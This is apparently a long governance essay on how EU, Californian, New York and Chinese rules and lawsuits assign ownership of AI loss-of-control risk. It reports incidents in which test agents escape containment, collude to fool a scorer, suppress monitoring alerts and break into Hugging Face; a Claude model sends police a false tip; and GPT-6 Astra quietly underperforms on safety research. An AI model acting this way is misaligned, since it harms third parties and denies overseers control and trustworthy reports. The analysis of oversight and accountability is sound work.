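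The Code largely settles whether loss of control is a systemic risk. Signatories must identify systemic risks themselves, but they must also assess four specified risks whatever they find: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is very close to the plain definition and sets no minimum number of deaths, so a signatory must assess the danger even if it considers a catastrophe far-fetched.

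The Code also lists tendencies that could lead to a systemic risk. Two of them, "colluding" with other AI systems and "lawlessness", describe the agents in case A rather well. Lawlessness means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have. An assessor who uses this list is much more likely to think of an escape than one who uses the headings in ISO/IEC 42005, the guidance on impact assessments.

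To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the provider goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes scenarios of how people could lose control of the model, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
2. It defines risk tiers, based on what a model can do, that are measurable and include at least one tier the model has not reached.
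3. It compares the model with the tiers, adding a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail.
4. It goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, restricts or withdraws the model as necessary, and repeats the assessment.

Suppose a provider measures how often a model escapes from a guarded test network. Tier 1 starts at 10% of attempts, tier 2 at 50% and tier 3 at 90%. The provider decides that a tier 2 model is acceptable only if automated monitors can cut off its computers. A new model escapes in 42% of attempts. The provider adds a margin of 10 percentage points, and the resulting 52% puts the model in tier 2. The provider must therefore have the monitors working before it proceeds.

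These numbers are invented, but a real provider would also have to set its own, because the Code calls for "appropriate" tiers and an "appropriate" margin without giving figures for either. If this provider had set tier 2 at 60%, it could have gone ahead with the same model without the monitors.

This has the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, since the company sets the criteria by which it judges itself. But there are two improvements. First, a signatory must have tiers for loss of control, whereas for other systemic risks it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. That probably explains why OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties, has three tiers for loss of control while its *Preparedness Framework* has none. Second, the signatory must send the AI Office a report, normally by the time it releases the model, that justifies accepting the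 risk and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The AI Office therefore sees the criteria and can object to them.

Signatories also commit to defining who is responsible for managing these risks, though the Code lets them divide the responsibilities to suit their own structure.

### Incidents and fines in the EU

The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights law. The five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks and a model copying itself out of secure storage. Case A would fall under that category if the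 break-in was serious enough.

A reluctant developer could argue, however, that the five-day reporting deadline does not apply to a break-in that injured nobody, exposed no personal data and did little damage, because it was not a "serious incident". The Code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches as such. The argument is weak because the Code must also be interpreted in light of its purpose, but a company facing bad publicity might still try it.

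The deadlines also depend on when the developer notices the incident. California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days afterwards. A five-day limit would not have started until then.

The duties for models with systemic risk have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaching them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has also been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €1.5 billion for a provider with a turnover of €50 billion. The seriousness of the breach affects the fine, but the maximum does not rise with the number of people the model endangers.

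### SB 53 and the model that evades control

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

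The law's central term is "catastrophic risk", which combines an amount of harm with a type of behaviour. The amount is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have materially contributed by doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
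- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The agents in case A do two of these things, carrying out a cyberattack without oversight and evading their developer's control. But if they injure nobody and do $2 million of damage, the incident is far below the required size.

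Case A may still reveal a catastrophic risk. The definition covers future harm that is foreseeable and material, so a small escape could be good evidence that a large one might happen. A developer that read the law sensibly would reassess the risk after case A, even though the event itself was far below the threshold.

The reporting rules differ because they apply to events that have already happened. SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. The same condition applies when somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Deception by a model can count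 without any injury, but only if, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, the model used it to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The table applies these rules and the Code's deadlines to some invented escapes.

| What happens | Large enough for a catastrophe under SB 53? | Must the developer report it under SB 53? | Must a signatory report it under the EU Code? |
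|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: no injuries, $2 million of damage | No | Only if the agents also deceived the developer | Within 5 days, if the breach is serious |
| A model copies itself to outside servers and nobody can delete it, but it does no damage yet | No | Only if the model also deceived the developer | Within 5 days, if the breach is serious |
| Escaped agents disrupt a clinic and one patient suffers a serious injury | No | Yes | Yes |
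| Escaped agents do $900 million of property damage | No | Only if the agents also deceived the developer | Yes |
| Escaped agents cause 51 deaths in one incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model on the outside servers is the most troubling example. People have lost control of it in the plainest sense, because they can no longer shut it down, but SB 53 might not require the developer to tell anyone until somebody got hurt. The developer might have to report the escape sooner if the model tricked the monitoring system. But if the model got out simply by acting faster than the engineers could, as the agents in case A do when they ignore an order to stop, there may have been no deception to report.

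The words "single incident" also exclude damage that adds up over separate incidents. Twenty escapes that each did $100 million of damage would total $2 billion, but none would be catastrophic under the law.

With numerical thresholds, developers can tell in advance what the law covers, and officials don't have to read hundreds of reports about agents that opened the wrong file. But SB 53 mostly measures the damage that follows a loss of control, even though the loss of control itself is the more useful warning.

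The real version of case A exposed this gap within seven months. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), relaying reporting by Politico, says the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger California's disclosure rules. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway. In August the company, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. It also asked the state to make developers monitor these models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information.

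OpenAI's wording would cover case A if the agents reached confidential data. It would not cover the model that copies itself to rented servers, because no third party's secrets would be involved. The law's procedure for updating definitions doesn't help here, because the Department of Technology's annual recommendations cover the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers subject to the law, but not those of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

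### Explaining a risk and reducing it

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it identifies catastrophic risks, sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models. But the law sets no standard for any of this. According to a California Legislature analysis, it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

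A developer could therefore comply by publishing a weak framework and following it to the letter. A demanding framework is legally riskier because failing to follow it is a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, according to another California Legislature analysis. Because of that risk, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less.

SB 53 turns voluntary promises into legal duties. A developer that ignores its own safety framework now breaks the law, whereas before it mostly risked embarrassment. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Competitors, journalists and customers can compare what different companies promise in their published frameworks. Publication works best when someone outside the company reads the documents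 and complains about weak ones.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends this division of work. Developers have most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own risk management and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. The report treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It also says California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

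In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California's rules would diverge from national and international standards still in development.

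Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to write new AI safety rules, "reviving parts of a bill he vetoed two years ago" (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Newsom objected in 2024 that it imposed strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. This objection looks weaker after the Hugging Face incident, because the models that did the damage were still being tested and had no users outside the company.

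The public would learn fairly little from the reports that SB 53 does require. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a victim that knows where an attack came from does not have to rely on the developer to report it.

### New York, Washington and Beijing

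New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the final version closely tracks SB 53 in many respects, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that both laws require large developers to publish frameworks with thresholds for catastrophic risk. Case A would probably be too small to count as a reportable incident in New York as well. Developers there have only 72 hours to report incidents that qualify.

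The main difference is who can change the rules. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services with broad power to make regulations. If the first reports are vague, this office may be able to demand better ones without waiting for the legislature.

In September 2026, OpenAI was still urging Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Some federal bills would go further than the state laws. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, names loss of control and describes it by a system's behaviour, such as undermining oversight or shutdown. It would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before releasing them.

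Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress in 2026. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An event like case A would hardly ever meet that test, because a small escape suggests that something worse may happen but not that it will happen soon. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a rule like this, the developer would have less to explain in ordinary times, and the government could act only once a catastrophe was imminent.

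China has the most explicit official language about loss of control. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and China's cybersecurity emergency centre published in September 2025, makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. It warns that AI systems might copy themselves, acquire outside resources and compete with people for control. The framework is non-binding guidance, so it creates no penalties and does not make any particular company answerable for the danger. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, mostly cover content, personal data and the duties of companies that offer services to the public. They do not apply to research that a company keeps to itself.

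### Lawsuits under older laws

Plaintiffs in California are also using laws that are not specific to AI. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and others. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a section of its civil code on public nuisances. The state argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with their usual protections removed, in an environment they could break out of.

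Under this approach, the state has to show unlawful, unfair or misleading business conduct, or a public nuisance, but not 51 victims. It can ask a court to order changes as well as penalties. The complaint treats loss of control as the company's failure, much as Tucker, Dignum and Ericson did in their criticism of the UN panel.

It also alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state learned the number during an investigation, after a much-publicised attack. If the allegation is true, it is strong evidence that reporting rules based on injury and damage miss most cases.

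The same month, four non-profit organisations made a broader claim, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over a series of what they call loss of control events. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists, among others, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The non-profits want a court order rather than damages. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs under this law have to show that they themselves lost money or property, and most people whom a loss of control might harm in future have lost nothing yet.

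Courts had not decided either case by early December. If the plaintiffs win, developers will be liable for small escapes under general law, even where SB 53 doesn't cover them. But a lawsuit starts after something has gone wrong, and a judge would have to decide what counts as adequate containment without a standard from SB 53.

### A duty to the public or another risk to the company

The third premise of the argument that nobody owns the risk was that no instrument other than registers and impact assessments assigns it to someone able to reduce it. Article 55 appears to do so. The Act requires a model's provider to mitigate risks to society, and the Code names loss of control as one of those risks. The provider is able to reduce the risk because it trains the model, chooses its safeguards and decides when to release it. On this view the premise is false, at least for models on the EU market.

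A sceptic would answer that companies deal with laws by listing them in their risk registers. The entry would be a breach of the AI Act, with a fine of up to 3% of turnover and the head of compliance as its owner. The company would again be treating a danger to strangers as a danger to itself, and it might respond with better paperwork. A compliance officer can succeed by producing a report the AI Office accepts, even if the model is no safer.

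This objection has some merit, but it is too broad. Airlines also list safety violations as a business risk, and nobody concludes from this that aviation law leaves no one responsible for crashes. Any law that works on a company does so partly by making the company worse off if it disobeys. The important question is whether the cheapest way to avoid the penalty also reduces the danger. In aviation it usually does, because the regulator sets the acceptable failure rate and inspects the planes.

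The laws on AI do less well on this test, and California's SB 53 does worst. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 billion dollars or euros and would halve the chance of an escape. A developer that never mentions the measure in its framework does not violate SB 53 by failing to adopt it. A developer that promises the measure and then drops it risks a $1 million penalty, a thousandth of what it saves. Developers can therefore avoid the penalty at little cost without making an escape any less likely. The sceptic is mostly right here. SB 53 holds developers accountable for what they have said about the risk, and leaves accountability for the risk itself to other laws.

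In the EU, the Commission could decide that a provider without this measure had failed to mitigate a systemic risk. A provider with a turnover of €50 billion could then be fined up to €1.5 billion, which is more than the measure costs. If the provider considered only the fine, it would pay for the measure only if it thought the chance of receiving the maximum was above two-thirds. That is a high probability to expect when a new regulator is handling a technical dispute. But the Commission can also restrict the model, and losing European sales for a few months might cost more than the fine, which could give the provider enough reason to adopt the measure and reduce the danger.

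The premise therefore fails for the EU, provided the Commission is able and willing to reject a provider's reasons for accepting a risk. The experts who led the Code's drafting were not sure it would be. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the Code, they recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and paying well above usual government salaries. They also complained that constant urgent deadlines left no one at the office free to follow the latest advances in AI and work out how those advances affected the office's work.

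## Failures that begin inside the developer's own systems

The duties in the AI Act are easiest to enforce once a developer has released a model. The best-documented failures of 2026 happened before release, while developers were testing models or using them for research on their own computers. The most serious one harmed a company that had no part in the test.

### Where a failure starts and where the harm lands

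A failure can start in one place and do harm in another. The hospital appointments agent goes wrong at a customer's site and harms patients there, while in case A the failure is internal but the harm is external. The term "internal deployment" describes who uses a system and is a poor guide to who could get hurt.

Companies tend to organise their risk documents around products. A product has a manager who can own its entry in the risk register, customers who complain when something goes wrong, and a launch date by which somebody should finish the impact assessment. A research model may have none of these. The developer may also be the first victim, and its staff will then probably treat the failure as an outage or a security breach. They could repair the damage well without asking who else the same behaviour might harm.

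Stix and colleagues argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the AI systems researchers understand least are those used only inside a company. They note that other experts see internal deployment as a potential loophole in rules meant to reduce systemic risk. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal systems are often configured differently from released ones, with more privileged access and higher-stakes work. When one AI system can change the code that others depend on, no single check, such as a periodic audit, captures the combined risk. Yet most legal duties begin at external release, so an assessment tied to release may come after the riskiest stage, or never if the developer doesn't plan to release the model.

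### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The event closely resembles case A, except that no engineer told the agents to stop, because nobody at OpenAI knew the attack was happening.

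Hugging Face was the main outside victim. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, according to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*.

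The table combines the technical report with the summary in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people could see | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who handled the outage in July still did not know about the board |
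| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents' activity took down an internal software service, and responders found that its administrator-level security had failed | Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not notice |
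| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public |

OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly picked up damage to OpenAI but missed the damage to Hugging Face. On 17 July the company was still treating the break-in as a possible risk to itself, and the alert that led it to discover its part in the attack on Hugging Face also concerned its own computers. By 19 July agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Some of these agents ran on another internal model and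 used material that earlier agents had left behind. None of this contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, but without it OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover its part in that attack.

Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI was unaware of the break-in for about a week. California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its staff found the credentials and contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies then matched their evidence. On either account, Hugging Face had detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

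Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' motives. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to get past.

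The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and mostly examined the period from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's investigation. They could explain fairly well why the agents acted, but not why people failed to stop them, which matters more for deciding who owned the risk. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any redactions important to their conclusions.

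One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could redact it and will decide whom to invite next time. This is a fair criticism of the arrangement but a less convincing reason to distrust the findings, since many of them embarrass OpenAI.

OpenAI acknowledges that it did not monitor the models' written reasoning in these tests, although it already did so in many training runs and in most internal coding work. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Switching off some safeguards made sense in a test of the models' full ability, but monitoring the agents would hardly have affected their scores, so the purpose of the test does not explain why monitoring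 was missing.

### Anthropic's tests on live websites

On 18 July, five days after the Hugging Face attack ended, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told it to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description.

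The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", as Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports.

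This looks more like careless supervision than loss of control. The model seems to have broken no explicit rule about forms, and there is no sign that Anthropic tried to stop it and failed. If a company tells a model to try things out on random websites, the model will sooner or later send something to a person who has to take it seriously. Someone doing an impact assessment could have predicted that without any theory of misaligned AI.

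Other actions were closer to a small version of case A. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models running commands on an outside server and reaching data that should have required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. That is probably right, though a good police spam filter was part of the reason in Philadelphia.

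Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It had the authority to do this before July, and the people who could have been harmed had no way to ask for it.

Anthropic had also been slow to find more serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three. Staff discovered the fourth in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, although Anthropic had held a record of it since January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This is reassuring, though the search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in its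 first stage.

Anthropic and the outside partner that built all the tests are both plausible owners of the four cases. A misconfiguration connected the tests to the internet while Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation. The partner may have been better placed to prevent the error, but Anthropic had the model and the transcripts, and it notified the victims. Failures can also start at a public body. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, so even a government evaluator needs someone responsible for containing the models it tests.

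### A model that did worse on safety research

OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident to build a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none. However, GPT-6 Astra had a different problem, which did no visible harm outside the company.

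On 4 November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles in safety research without saying so. OpenAI then compared matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research, and about 16% when they were described as research on making models more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

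If the gap carried over to real projects that relied entirely on the model, safety work would take 1.6 times as long as the same work under the other description. People on real projects might notice, so the delay could be much smaller. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the company did not find the exact cause.

OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. It says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Staff could have dealt with a refusal by discussing the task or giving it to somebody else. If the model quietly does bad work, they may conclude that a promising idea has failed.

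The developer is harmed first here, because it gets worse research than it paid for. A risk register might list this as lower productivity, and an impact assessment might omit it, since nobody outside the company has been harmed. The public could be harmed later if poor safety research left a flaw in a model that better work would have caught. By then it would be almost impossible to trace the harm back to a few abandoned experiments.

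The developer also has less commercial incentive to investigate this gap than it would if the model secretly did worse at capabilities research instead. That would delay new products, and managers would want to know why, whereas slow safety research may not lose the company any sales. OpenAI deserves some credit for investigating the problem and publishing the result anyway.

### The law on internal use

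The AI Act has two exemptions for research and development. Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

OpenAI could argue that the break-in at Hugging Face resulted from a pre-release test and that the Act therefore does not apply. The Commission could reply that the test became real-world testing once the agents reached live servers. But the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory in order to gather data, and nobody at OpenAI intended these agents to attack Hugging Face. The Commission probably has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, than about the research model that did most of the damage.

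Lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument could focus on whether the developer had properly assessed the models it sells, given what its research had revealed about how they behave, rather than on the test itself.

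The exemption has a sensible purpose, which is to let researchers experiment without first satisfying a regulator. A university group with one small model poses little danger. But the ExploitGym experiments used tens of thousands of agents, and the developer had deliberately removed some of their safeguards. The law is least clear about these experiments, in which the developer was taking the greatest risk with other people's computers.

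California's SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its own models. A large developer's published framework must address the risk that models get around oversight during such use. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries at least give a public body regular information about dangers that customers aren't there to report.

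Such a summary would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The break-in came only fourteen days after the alert of 27 June, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports, so a quarterly report could easily have arrived too late. The on-call staff saw no need to stop the run, so they are unlikely to have described the alert as evidence of what the law calls a catastrophic risk. Even if they had, SB 53 gives the office no power to halt a test.

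GPT-6 Astra's poor safety research might not require an incident report either. Abandoning a working solution without saying so is deceptive in the ordinary sense, but a developer could plausibly argue that it undermined research rather than the controls or monitoring that SB 53 protects.

### Three official responses

California's lawsuit is the most advanced of the official actions. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November, asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His public nuisance claim concerns the danger to infrastructure, institutions and the public, which extends well beyond Hugging Face's losses. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts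 and disable monitoring.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* offers evidence that the challenge is widely known, reporting that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. But a company will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen a hazard if the whole industry knows about it, so OpenAI's reply partly supports the state's claim that the attack was foreseeable.

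The state brought this case, not the victim. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a statement included in OpenAI's first disclosure of the incident (OpenAI, 2026). Cooperating may well have been the best choice for Hugging Face. But it shows why the public cannot rely only on victims to hold developers to account, since a victim may gain more from a good relationship with the developer than from a lawsuit.

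The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. That power is better suited to a company that exaggerates its safety to customers than to one whose research agents damage a stranger's servers, and the inquiry could end without a case.

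The European Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company by 6 December. It sent both companies requests for information in October, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing their replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. Stanciuc reports that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. If they do open, the dispute over the research exemption may get its first real test.

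### A failed owner or no owner

In the first two cases, the developers clearly had the authority a risk owner needs, and both had the power to act sooner. OpenAI's staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs within hours of the alert on 19 July, and Anthropic was able to disconnect its tests from the internet. The Hugging Face and Philadelphia incidents are better described as failures by a risk owner than as risks without one.

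OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That exact combination was probably hard to predict, but by 27 June responders knew that agents in a hacking test were using an internal service to communicate and move through the network. That was enough reason to stop the run and find out why. The attack came from tests that began in July, so stopping one run would not have prevented it by itself. Someone also had to be responsible for deciding whether the next tests were safe to start.

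OpenAI as a company owned the risk, but it is less clear who inside it did. It now plans to specify which teams must respond to misaligned behaviour, and who has the right to pause activity, isolate systems and notify anyone affected. A company would not normally need to clarify these rights if its staff had already understood them, so possibly no individual at OpenAI owned the risk.

The timing gives some support to the view that nobody owned the risk. In June, the on-call staff had to weigh interrupting a test against a danger to organisations that did not know the test existed and had no representative in the decision. California's lawsuit came 142 days later. It can give OpenAI a reason to act differently next time, but it could not have influenced the decision in June. This is a real gap in accountability, but it does not show that nobody could have reduced the danger.

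The safety research case comes closest to a risk without an owner. OpenAI can retrain the model or stop using it for this work, but no outsider has suffered a loss that a court could recognise, and the company might never have to pay for the harm that poor research allows later. METR has proposed that companies systematically log misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the most serious incidents, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. Such a log might be the only evidence outsiders get of a fault like GPT-6 Astra's.

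## What it takes to own a risk inside a company

OpenAI could have stopped the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but it may have been nobody's job at the company to decide whether to stop them. A company can act on a danger only through particular people, so it matters who they are and what they can do.

### Four conditions of ownership

ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of the vocabulary standard ISO 31073, defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". An entity can be a committee. A company could appear to satisfy this definition by typing a job title into its risk register. An owner who can really reduce a danger has to meet four conditions:

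1. The company has named the owner, and the staff who run its AI systems know who it is.
2. Warnings reach the owner early enough to act on.
3. The owner can stop the work without first persuading the people who want it to continue.
4. The owner answers to somebody who can impose a cost for managing the risk badly, such as dismissal or a fine.

The last two conditions spell out the definition's terms "authority" and "accountability". The definition omits the first two, but ownership fails without them. Nobody can hold an unnamed person to account, and someone who learns of a problem a week later cannot use their authority to stop the AI agent in time.

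An owner can meet the conditions for one kind of harm but not for another. The head of product at the hospital appointments company would soon hear about a lost contract but might never hear about a late diagnosis.

### Owning, overseeing and auditing

It is easy to mistake the people who check on a risk owner for the owner. The three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, is the usual way to distinguish them. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies it to companies that provide AI. The first line is the department that builds and runs the system, the second is the risk management department that checks the first line's work, and the third is the internal auditors, who independently examine both departments.

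Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). He argued that it could help a company find dangers that no team covers and help the board of directors oversee managers. The first line owns the risk, since its managers decide what the company builds and runs. The second line advises and challenges them. The third line, the auditors, reports to the board and makes no operating decisions, because auditors could hardly judge their own decisions independently. The board oversees all three lines and can replace a risk owner who does the job badly.

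Under this model, the manager of OpenAI's hacking tests would have owned the decision about the alert of 27 June, when on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A risk manager would have written the rule on which alerts must stop a run, and objected if the run continued. An auditor could have raised a false alarm months earlier to see whether it reached anyone with the authority to act.

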